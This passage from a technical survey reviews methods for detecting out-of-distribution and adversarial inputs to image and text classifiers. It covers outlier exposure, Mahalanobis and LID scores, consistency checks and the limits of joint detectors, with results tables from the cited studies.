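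On Swin-B, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.87, the best of the four, but its FPR95 was 69%, worse than that of the maximum softmax probability. Hassan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the last step before classification, which usually averages each feature over the whole image and so discards how much it varies from place to place. Adding this variation back cut the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 to 37%.

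### Training on example outliers

These scores work on a finished network. Outlier exposure changes the training instead, by showing the network a set of pictures that belong to none of its classes. The loss is

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a training picture x with label y. The second part, whose weight is λ, is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier x′. If the road-sign network gives a picture of a cow probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the second part is 2.40. If it gives each class a probability of one third, the second part falls to its minimum of 1.10. After training, one can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

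In the tests by Liang and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.96 and cut FPR95 from 37% to 15%. The gains were uneven, however. FPR95 fell from 43% to 2.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and from 53% to 36% on CIFAR-100, but rose slightly on handwritten digits, from 24% to 26%. This suggests that the network partly learns what the particular outliers it was trained on look like, so the benefit depends on whether the designer can guess what kind of unusual input it will receive.

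Hein and colleagues tried a similar method that uses smoothed random noise as the outliers, so it needs no guess about real objects. Their 2018 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which other inputs such training helps with. The AUROC of confidence for house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.978, while for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, it went from 0.856 to 0.850. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also searches near each noise picture for the pictures that get the highest confidence, and trains the network to be less confident in them. ACET unexpectedly lowered the network's average confidence in ordinary photographs attacked with PGD from 1.00 to 0.63, although the network had seen no such photographs in training. Their AUROC rose from 0.034 to 0.512, which is still about chance.

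### How the training recipe changes the result

Researchers usually test OOD detectors on networks trained with a plain procedure, while engineers often use more elaborate training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how much this difference matters by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight OOD datasets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

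Classifiers got better at detecting OOD inputs as their accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the plain training recipe. Above that, detection got slightly worse on average, although many people had assumed it would keep improving. The decline is very weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), but some recipes did much worse than others when averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
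|---|---|---|
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of the same picture) | 77.6% | 0.90 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 78.6% | 0.80 |
| TorchVision 2 (combines many techniques) | 80.9% | 0.74 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ budget 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ budget 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.71 |

Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy regularisation, as in CutMix and TorchVision 2, compresses the features into a smaller space and narrows the range of the top logits, so ordinary and OOD images overlap more.

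Adversarial training may make it harder for one network to handle both kinds of anomaly. Networks trained with a large budget were more resistant to attacks but much worse at detecting clean OOD pictures. It isn't clear that the robustness itself caused this, since these networks also became much worse at ordinary classification. With very small budgets, detection hardly changed.

An analysis of variance supports the idea that no detector is best in general. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The choice of detector explained only 7% and the training recipe 10%, but the specific pairing of detector and recipe explained another 21%. Some of the most successful methods adjust unusually large feature values, and they did best on the plain recipe that their inventors had probably used. GRAM, which checks whether features occur together in the usual way, lost less than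 two points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed.

The study also tested whether OOD detectors only pick out inputs that are hard for the network to classify. This is partly true of the maximum softmax probability, which separated OOD pictures from correctly classified ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ordinary ones with only 0.68. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.89 and 0.84, and GRAM reached 0.90 in both cases. A detector based on confidence will therefore reject many blurred or awkwardly angled stop signs along with the tram crossings.

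All of this comes from one architecture, though a smaller test on vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

### Density and local dimensionality

Detectors of adversarial examples often start from the off-manifold hypothesis. If an attack moves a picture off the data manifold, its features may end up somewhere that ordinary pictures rarely reach. One way to check this is kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues applied to adversarial examples in 2017. If the network labels a picture "stop", the detector compares its features with those of the n training pictures of stop signs:

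density(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Each training picture adds nearly 1 if its features are very close and nearly 0 if they are far away, and σ sets what counts as close. A low density means that the network labeled the picture "stop" but its features are unlike those of other stop signs. The density test works best when the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where few training pictures lie. An attack that goes further can move the features into the middle of the wrong class, where the density is high. That would explain why Carlini and Wagner found that a density detector usually rated attacked CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely than the originals.

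Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, measures how the neighbours are arranged. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, while in a solid block it takes in about eight times as many. The rate of growth reveals the number of dimensions in which the neighbours spread out. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

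LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

If a picture's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives an LID of 1.7. For a second picture, with neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, it gives 15. The second picture has no close neighbours, but several at nearly the same distance. We would expect this pattern for a point slightly off a surface, because even the nearest part of the surface is some way away.

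Ma and colleagues computed the LID at every layer of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. They labeled pictures with random noise as normal so that the detector would not just respond to noise. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported later in 2018 that the detector missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

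LID and the nearest-neighbour score use the same distances, but LID depends only on their ratios. Multiplying all the distances by ten makes the nearest-neighbour score ten times larger and leaves the LID unchanged. A picture of a cow could therefore be very far from every road sign and still have an ordinary LID.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Pang and colleagues (2018) changed the training to make attacks easier to detect. Ordinary cross-entropy only rewards a high probability for the correct class, regardless of how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. A stop sign can therefore get 0.936 for stop, 0.047 for speed limit and 0.017 for yield. Reverse cross-entropy makes the network divide the remaining probability evenly.

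The method gives each training picture a reversed label, with 0 for the correct class and 1/(K − 1) for each of the others. For a stop sign this is (0, ½, ½). The network learns to match these labels with the loss

L = −Σ_{k≠y} (1/(K − 1)) · log p_k(x)

The network thus learns to give the correct class the lowest logit and the wrong classes roughly equal logits. After training, one reverses the sign of every logit, so the correct class has the highest logit and the wrong classes' logits remain roughly equal.

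The detector checks for this pattern by setting aside the top class, rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1, and computing their entropy, a measure of how even they are. For the stop sign with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the last two rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. Their entropy is 0.58, and the maximum for two classes is 0.69. An attack that pushes a stop sign towards "speed limit" tends to leave "stop" as a strong runner-up, which makes the remaining probabilities uneven and lowers the entropy. The training also clusters each class's features more tightly, which helps density detectors. In the original tests, an attacker who knew about the detector could still get past it, but had to make larger changes to the picture.

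Outlier exposure trains a network to give all K classes equal probability on pictures that belong to none of them. Reverse cross-entropy also trains for equal probabilities, but only among the K − 1 wrong classes and on ordinary pictures, so it needs no examples of the anomaly.

### Disagreement under small changes

Another approach is to change the picture slightly and see whether the network's answer changes too. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2018, simplifies the picture by using fewer colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels together. The score is the largest difference that any of these simplifications makes to the probabilities:

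score(x) = max_s ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

Here s(x) is a simplified version of the picture, and a high score suggests an attack. This assumes that a real stop sign still looks like a stop sign after simplification, whereas an adversarial perturbation depends on fine detail that simplification destroys.

How well this works depends on the data. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes nearly all of a perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Photographs contain many intermediate values. Suppose an attacker shifts every value by 8/255, and we then round to eight levels, about 36/255 apart. If the values are evenly spread, about 78% of them round to the same level as before and the other 22% jump by a whole level, so the average shift is still 8/255. In a purely linear classifier like the one in the previous section, rounding would remove hardly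 any of the attack's effect. Smoothing is more promising for photographs, because the changes to neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs and partly cancel out.

The October 2026 study by Kalita and Singh tests this idea more broadly. It applies six mild changes to each picture: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint random noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. It then computes a consistency score,

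C = ½ · S + ½ · (1 − D)

where S is the share of the six changes that leave the label the same and D is the average change in the top probability. If a picture keeps its label under five of the six changes and its confidence moves by 0.10 on average, its score is ½ · 0.833 + ½ · 0.90 = 0.87.

In every family of networks, the consistency score was worse than plain confidence at detecting ordinary mistakes on clean images. In one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the maximum softmax probability, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

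A short proof in the same study helps to explain this. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the top two logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when one alters the picture. The label can only change if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

If the logits are 5, 2 and 1, the margin between the top two is 3, so the logits have to move a Euclidean distance of at least 2.12 before the label can change. The network's original output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same margin. On clean pictures with similar margins, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

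If this argument is right, consistency should also help when something has inflated the margin. Random noise in a picture often does this by making networks overconfident. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the consistency score detected errors better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful change, presumably because it removes some of the noise. However, a detector that combined consistency with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy pictures unless its training had included similar noise. A grainy photograph can also produce an unstable answer, so instability is not specific evidence of an attack.

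### Confidence and consistency on both kinds of input

The other cause of an inflated margin is an adversarial attack. Kalita and Singh wrote down their predictions before running these experiments, which makes the results more convincing. They used a PGD attack that was not adapted to the detector. The table compares the AUROC of confidence, given in the first section, with that of three other scores on the same 14 networks.

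| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency, random noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Movement of the features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

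Consistency stays well above chance under attack and beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. It gets worse as the budget grows, probably because a stronger attack pushes the picture so far into the wrong class that mild changes no longer bring it back.

Consistency checks need changes to the picture that can remove part of the perturbation, such as blur or compression. With random noise alone, consistency fails against strong attacks in much the same way as confidence. At 8/255, attacked pictures were more stable under noise than clean ones. As in the linear example in the previous section, random changes mostly cancel out, so they do little to undo the perturbation.

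The best detector of attacks in the table measures how far the features in the network's last hidden layer move under the same six changes, without using the label. But it is the worst of the four on both sets of OOD pictures. On those sets, confidence does slightly better than the full consistency score, and noise alone does best on house numbers, which the researchers had not predicted.

OOD pictures tend to have low confidence and low consistency, while pictures attacked with PGD have high confidence and low consistency, so a low consistency score alone does not show which kind of input the network has received.

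These results assume an attacker who ignores the detector. Kalita and Singh also tried an adaptive attack, designed to evade the detector, on four of the networks. It searches for a perturbation that makes the network answer wrongly and keeps that answer stable under the six changes. A weight λ sets how much stability matters. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack computes gradients as if compression left the picture unchanged.

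| Weight on stability (λ) | Budget | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/255 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4/255 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4/255 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 0 | 8/255 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 8/255 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, the AUROC of consistency falls to 0.09 and 0.05, which means attacked pictures usually look more stable than clean ones. But the attack then changes the label in fewer than one case in ten. Most of the pictures that get past the detector are still classified correctly and do little harm.

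The middle setting, a perturbation budget of 8/255, is more worrying because the attacker still succeeds 86% of the time and the detector's AUROC drops to 0.67. An attacker who can try several perturbations on a stop sign would probably find one that fools the classifier and looks stable enough to pass the detector.

Consistency held up better at the narrower task of finding the misclassified pictures among the attacked ones. Its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87 at every weight, while that of confidence was never above 0.50. It seems hard for the attack to make a wrong answer as stable as a right one. However, the study tried only one adaptive objective, with 20 steps per picture, so a better attack might produce answers that are both wrong and stable.

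## Can one score catch both kinds?

The scores described so far tend to suit either adversarial examples or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed a score for both, based on how far an input's features are from those of the nearest class. Researchers still use the score as a standard baseline for new joint detectors.

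### The Mahalanobis score

The method works on a finished classifier and leaves its weights alone. It first computes the features h(x) of every training picture in the last hidden layer and averages them within each class, which gives a class mean μ_c. It then measures how the features vary around their own class mean and pools the result over all classes into one covariance matrix, Ω. The score of a new picture x is

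M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Ω⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a higher score means a more normal input. Changes in directions where ordinary pictures vary little count for more.

Suppose a network has two features, and stop signs have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is an unremarkable one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is four standard deviations away.

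Lee and colleagues justify the score by linking it to softmax. If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax. If we add speed-limit signs to the example, with a mean of (8, 0) and the same variances, the logit for stop exceeds the logit for speed limit by 8 − 2h₁, where h₁ is the first feature. The network is 98.2% confident that (2, 0) is a stop sign and 99.97% confident that (0, 2) is. The second feature doesn't affect the confidence because the two classes do not differ in it, so (0, 2) gets the higher confidence even though it is the stranger point.

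Two additions improve the basic score. One is to change the picture slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

ODIN makes a similar change to the input, but to raise the probability of the chosen class instead of the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis detector also computes a score M_ℓ at the end of every block of layers, with separate means and a separate covariance for each block, and combines the scores in a weighted sum, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). A logistic regression sets the weights α_ℓ by learning to tell ordinary inputs from anomalous ones, so the full detector needs example anomalies before use.

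### The results in 2018

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, ODIN detected 45.6% of pictures from LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, while the full Mahalanobis detector detected 90.9%. The effect of each addition is clearest for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers (SVHN) as OOD inputs.

| Score | House numbers detected | AUROC |
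|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.47% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer only | 54.51% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with changed input | 92.26% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with all layers | 91.45% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 96.42% | 0.991 |

The plain distance does much worse than ODIN, but with either addition it does better than ODIN. Most of the improvement over ODIN therefore comes from parts of the method that need tuning.

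For attacks, Lee and colleagues compared their detector with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). On CIFAR-10 images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.822 for LID. The paper's introduction reports this as a rise in detection rate from 82.9% to 95.8%, but the results table lists AUROCs. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

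### Why directions with little variance matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the original explanation for why the score works. The score works well, but its main assumption, that all classes share one covariance, is probably false because the features of different classes in a trained classifier usually extend from the origin in different directions.

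They split the squared distance into one term per principal direction:

distance² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

Here y_i is how far the input is from the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the training data in that direction. They then tested the directions with the most and the least variance separately, on a ResNet with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10. (They computed the directions slightly differently for the two columns, subtracting the class means only for detection.)

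| Directions used | Accuracy at classifying CIFAR-10 | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The nine directions that contain nearly everything the classifier needs are less useful for detection than the other 503. Those 503 detect house numbers as well as the full score does, though they are almost useless for classification. Both house numbers and FGSM examples varied more than ordinary pictures in these directions, and dividing by a tiny λ_i magnifies the difference.

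This is probably why one score can respond to both kinds of anomaly. In the linear example from the second section, an attacked picture was an outlier only if ordinary pictures hardly varied in the direction of the attack. The Mahalanobis distance similarly compares how far an input deviates in each direction of feature space with how much ordinary inputs vary in that direction. But it then adds up the squared deviations, so the score doesn't show in which direction the input was unusual.

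If the useful information has little to do with classes, the score should work about as well without the class means. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to the whole training set and got the same AUROC of 0.939 for house numbers. (A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts this class-free distance from the original one.) The class-free score also did about as well on most attacks. The main exception was DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, removing the class means lowered the AUROC for DeepFool from 0.853 to 0.735.

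### How far this is one detector

Lee and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its pictures and 1,000 ordinary ones, and another for each attack. The detector that caught 90.9% of the LSUN scenes had been trained on other LSUN scenes. In practice, a detector can't be trained this way for an anomaly that has not happened yet, because nobody can collect examples of it.

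They also tried a more realistic set-up, in which the only anomalies used for tuning were ordinary pictures attacked with FGSM. This needs no real outliers, because anyone with the network can make FGSM examples. The table gives the AUROC for ResNets when the tuning used the same kind of anomaly as the test and when it used only FGSM. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps.

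| Anomalous inputs | CIFAR-10, same kind | CIFAR-10, FGSM only | CIFAR-100, same kind | CIFAR-100, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.823 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.910 |

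The FGSM columns show the closest the study comes to a single detector for both kinds, although the regressions for attacks also used noisy pictures as examples of normal inputs. On CIFAR-10 the detector works well except against DeepFool. On CIFAR-100 it still detects other attacks but is much worse at detecting OOD pictures. The share of LSUN scenes it catches falls from 90.9% to 56.6%, and the share of house numbers from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN tuned on real OOD data caught 62.7% of these house numbers, although Lee and colleagues write that their method tuned this way still beats it.

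Tuning on the wrong outliers can be worse than tuning on FGSM. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted the layer weights on house numbers, the AUROC for LSUN scenes on the CIFAR-100 ResNet was 0.434, worse than chance. Weights fitted on the scenes gave an AUROC of 0.925 on house numbers. It would be hard to predict which of the two datasets is better for tuning.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found an even larger failure with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. On Places365, another set of scenes, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.99 when its layer weights were fitted on Places365 and 0.03 when they were fitted on house numbers. With only the last layer, which needs no layer weights, it reached 0.97. At 0.03, the detector ranked almost every scene as more normal than the ordinary pictures.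 The regression had probably given some layers a negative weight. If house numbers are unusually close to a class mean at one layer, the regression counts closeness there as a sign of an abnormal input, so pictures far from the mean count as normal.

The 2018 paper offers a single formula that can detect both kinds of anomaly. Whether one fitted detector can detect both depends on the network and on what the designer used to tune the detector.

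### Combining layers without fitting weights

One way to avoid the problem is to choose the layers sensibly without fitting any weights. In *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that early layers tend to expose OOD pictures better, while some attacks show up only near the output. The second pattern makes sense if an attacked picture is very close to the original in the early layers and moves away as the network processes it.

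One method finds the smallest sphere that contains most of the training features for each class, once in an early layer and once in the logits, and gives the two resulting scores equal weight. On a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.990 for LSUN scenes and 0.971 for JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels. An older method that used only an early layer had AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.485, and the Mahalanobis score on the logits alone had 0.931 and 0.987. The combined score did less well against a version of BIM that stops as soon as the label changes, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.99 on five networks. The method used some out-of-distribution images to choose the early layer, though not to train the detector.

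Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, use no anomalies at all. At each layer, their detector finds the k nearest stored pictures and counts how many belong to each class. It compares the counts k_i with the proportions π_i that are usual for pictures with the same predicted label:

T = Σ_i k_i · ln(k_i / (k · π_i))

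Suppose the neighbours of pictures the network labels "stop" are usually 90% stop signs, 7% speed limit signs and 3% yield signs. A picture whose ten neighbours are nine stop signs and one speed limit sign gets T = 0.36. If the ten neighbours are instead four stop signs, five speed limit signs and one yield sign, T is 7.8.

The values of T are not comparable between layers, so the detector turns each into a p-value, the share of ordinary pictures with a T at least as large. Fisher's method then combines the layers by adding up the logarithms of their p-values. A p-value of 0.1 at one layer would not be alarming, but three layers with that value give a combined p-value of about 0.03 if the layers are independent. In practice the layers are dependent, because each computes its output from the one before. This is less of a problem if one sets the final threshold directly from the combined scores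 of ordinary pictures.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, this detector beat the Mahalanobis detector and four others at detecting attacks in almost all comparisons. On OOD pictures, it beat the two other methods that had not trained on outliers, but not the Mahalanobis detector, which had. To make the comparison fairer, Raghuram and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector only on classes of outliers that were missing from its training, but the training and test outliers still came from the same dataset.

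### Learning a boundary from many kinds of error

A designer can also train the detector on examples of as many kinds of problem input as possible. Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups. One group contained pictures the network classified correctly. The other combined OOD pictures, attacked pictures, pictures with damage such as blur or noise, and ordinary pictures the network misclassified. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the SVM received 2,058 numbers per picture: the 2,048 features of the last hidden layer and the ten class probabilities, sorted by size.

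The SVM's combined AUROC was 0.969 on CIFAR-10, 0.931 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 on ImageNet, compared with 0.925, 0.886 and 0.881 for the maximum softmax probability. Training the networks with outlier exposure raised the SVM's AUROC to 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet. The SVM was most useful on errors the network made with very high confidence. Among CIFAR-10 images with confidence above 0.99999, excluding PGD, the SVM had an AUROC of 0.922, while confidence had an AUROC of 0.513, close to chance.

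PGD examples were the exception. The combined SVM failed to detect them because the network's confidence was higher on them than on correctly classified pictures, while it was lower on every other kind of error. A separate SVM trained only on PGD detected them almost perfectly, and Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that PGD needs its own model. This is a problem for joint detection because PGD is the most widely used attack.

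They also left one kind of error out of the training to simulate an unknown anomaly. The AUROC fell only from 1.0 to 0.987 for house numbers, but from 0.999 to 0.822 for FGSM. Apparently, a detector trained on OOD pictures, damaged pictures and ordinary mistakes does not detect attacks very well.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, use examples of anomalies to choose paths, each made up of one neuron from every layer. The search starts with a random path and fits a sphere around the values that training pictures of one class produce on it. It then swaps one neuron at a time, keeping the change if the path detects more of the anomalies in a mixed set of pictures. After 5,000 swaps, which took more than five hours for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it keeps the best path. The final detector takes a vote among 21 paths belonging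 to the class the network predicts.

With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, the ResNet version caught 99% of LSUN scenes and 85% of Carlini-Wagner examples, but it used different paths for each. The search for the scene paths used Tiny ImageNet as its example anomalies, while the search for the attack paths used a mixture that included Carlini-Wagner examples. When the search for attack paths used only FGSM, the detector caught just 31% of Carlini-Wagner examples. The paper describes the FGSM paths as generalising well to other attacks, which is more accurate for some of its other networks.

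A cross-test on CIFAR-10 is more encouraging. Paths chosen using attacks were about as good at detecting OOD pictures as paths chosen using OOD pictures. Paths chosen using OOD pictures were slightly worse at detecting attacks than paths chosen using attacks in most cases, and much worse in a few. A designer who can run only one search should probably use a mixture of attacks.

### One threshold for every input

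Almost all of these figures are AUROCs or detection rates for one kind of anomaly at a time. A detector in a car has one threshold, and the kind of anomaly it will encounter isn't known in advance. Capelli and colleagues tested this situation directly in December 2025, along with a new method called multi-layer analysis for confidence scoring (MACS).

MACS checks whether the class estimates from a network's layers follow the usual pattern for the predicted label. It compresses the input to each layer, keeping the directions that the layer's weights amplify most, and sorts the results into clusters. Each cluster has a known mix of classes in the training data, so every layer yields a rough estimate of the class probabilities. Together, these estimates form a map of how the network reached its answer. The score is the cosine similarity between this map and the average map of training pictures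 that the network confidently and correctly assigned the same label. An attacked stop sign might look like a stop sign in most layers and like a speed limit sign only in the last few, which would give it an unusual map. MACS can be set up without any examples of anomalies.

The researchers set one threshold for each method so that it accepted 95% of the ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures that the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of each kind of anomaly that three methods missed on a vision transformer. The PGD and BIM attacks had a budget of 8/255.

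| Anomalous inputs | MACS | Maximum softmax probability | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 34% | 34% | 20% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 40% | 49% | 51% |
| BIM | 51% | 69% | 37% |
| PGD | 53% | 71% | 48% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| DeepFool | 23% | 30% | 43% |

Capelli and colleagues also included ordinary misclassified pictures and five levels of image damage. Across all twelve conditions, MACS missed 53% on average, compared with 60% for the maximum softmax probability and 58% for feature squeezing. MACS and feature squeezing both missed 60% on a second network, VGG16.

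They present MACS as the best overall compromise, and it does score best on their average. But on the OOD pictures and attacks alone, feature squeezing misses slightly fewer on the transformer (36% against 39%) and clearly fewer on VGG16 (43% against 54%). Feature squeezing is much slower, though. It added roughly 200 to 300 times the network's own running time, while MACS added about one to three times.

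The detection rates matter more than the ranking. All three methods missed between a third and two thirds of these anomalies on average, even though the attackers did not try to avoid detection and the threshold was strict enough to reject one in twenty correctly classified pictures. These results fall well short of the AUROCs above 0.95 in the 2018 paper, partly because nobody had tuned the detectors on the anomalies in the test.

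### Information lost in a joint alarm

Even a joint detector that caught every input of both kinds would not show whether the car should recover a label or abstain. The detectors of Gorbett and Blanchard and of Capelli and colleagues also raise the same alarm for blurred pictures and ordinary mistakes, when cleaning the lens or taking another picture might be enough.

The features often contain the missing information. Gorbett and Blanchard trained another linear SVM on the same 2,058 numbers to distinguish FGSM examples from CIFAR-100 pictures, and it had an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.634 for the maximum softmax probability. Some of these results call for caution, because the SVM also separated misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.970 for correctly classified ones, which should be easier. Some difference in how the datasets were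 prepared may have helped it.

Raghuram and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference. An attacked picture should be unusual for its predicted class but fairly typical of its true class, while an OOD picture need not be typical of any class. They therefore use two final scores. If q(c) is the combined p-value of a picture for class c, and ŷ is the predicted class, these are

OOD score = −ln q(ŷ)

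adversarial score = ln( max_{c ≠ ŷ} q(c) / q(ŷ) )

Suppose the network labels both an attacked stop sign and a tram-crossing sign "speed limit", and both have a p-value of 0.001 for that class. Both then have an OOD score of 6.9. But if the attacked sign has a p-value of 0.2 for "stop", and the tram-crossing sign's highest p-value for any other class is 0.002, their adversarial scores are 5.3 and 0.7 respectively. Raghuram and colleagues used each score for its own task, so someone still had to decide beforehand which kind of anomaly to look for.

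## Can a detector say which kind of input it has seen?

Raghuram and colleagues did not combine their two scores into a single decision. In 2022, Chiang and Lee attempted such a decision for text, with a detector that labels each input as in-distribution, adversarial or OOD. It did fairly well on most of the attacks they tried. However, its second half relies on the classifier being unsure about attacked texts, and an attacker can easily change that.

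### Texts, classifiers and attacks

Chiang and Lee used classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models whose developers first trained them to fill in missing words. Each classifier has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. Each had learned to label one of three datasets, which then counted as in-distribution:

- IMDB: long film reviews, positive or negative
- SST-2: short film reviews, with the same two labels
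- AG-News: news articles on world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology

The OOD inputs for each classifier came from the other two datasets and from Yelp Polarity, a collection of restaurant reviews.

The four attacks in the study, TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, replace words with synonyms one at a time until the label changes. They can't change every value slightly, as PGD does with pixels, because there is nothing halfway between two words. They differ mainly in which words they try first and how they choose the replacements. TF-adj is TextFooler with stricter limits on how far the text may differ from the original. The attacks changed fewer than a quarter of the words. The attacked texts came from a benchmark that Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) released with *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

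Most tests used 500 ordinary texts, 500 OOD texts and 500 adversarial ones. None of the adversarial texts was an altered version of an ordinary text in the same test.

### Abnormal early or abnormal late

Word choice alone was a poor guide. OOD texts usually, but not always, had a different mix of words from the training data. In one comparison for the AG-News classifier, film reviews were closer to the average training text than real news articles were. Adversarial texts had nearly the same mix of words as ordinary ones, as expected after a few synonym swaps.

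The classifier's internal features were more informative. Chiang and Lee computed a Gaussian score at every layer, fitted to 4,000 training texts per class. This score ranks texts in the same order as the Mahalanobis score in the previous section.

OOD texts looked abnormal from the first layer. They were easiest to detect at layer 2, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for the hardest pair of datasets. Adversarial texts looked normal for the first nine layers, then abruptly became abnormal in the last three. They were usually easiest to detect at the final layer, with an AUROC of at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 0.7 for BAE. This held for both language models and every combination of datasets and attacks, apart from some poor results for TF-adj, which had very few examples.

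One plausible explanation is that early layers mostly reflect vocabulary and style, which differ between restaurant and film reviews but hardly change when a word is swapped for a synonym. But the attack chose those synonyms for their effect on the label, so that effect has to appear somewhere before the output. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image networks.

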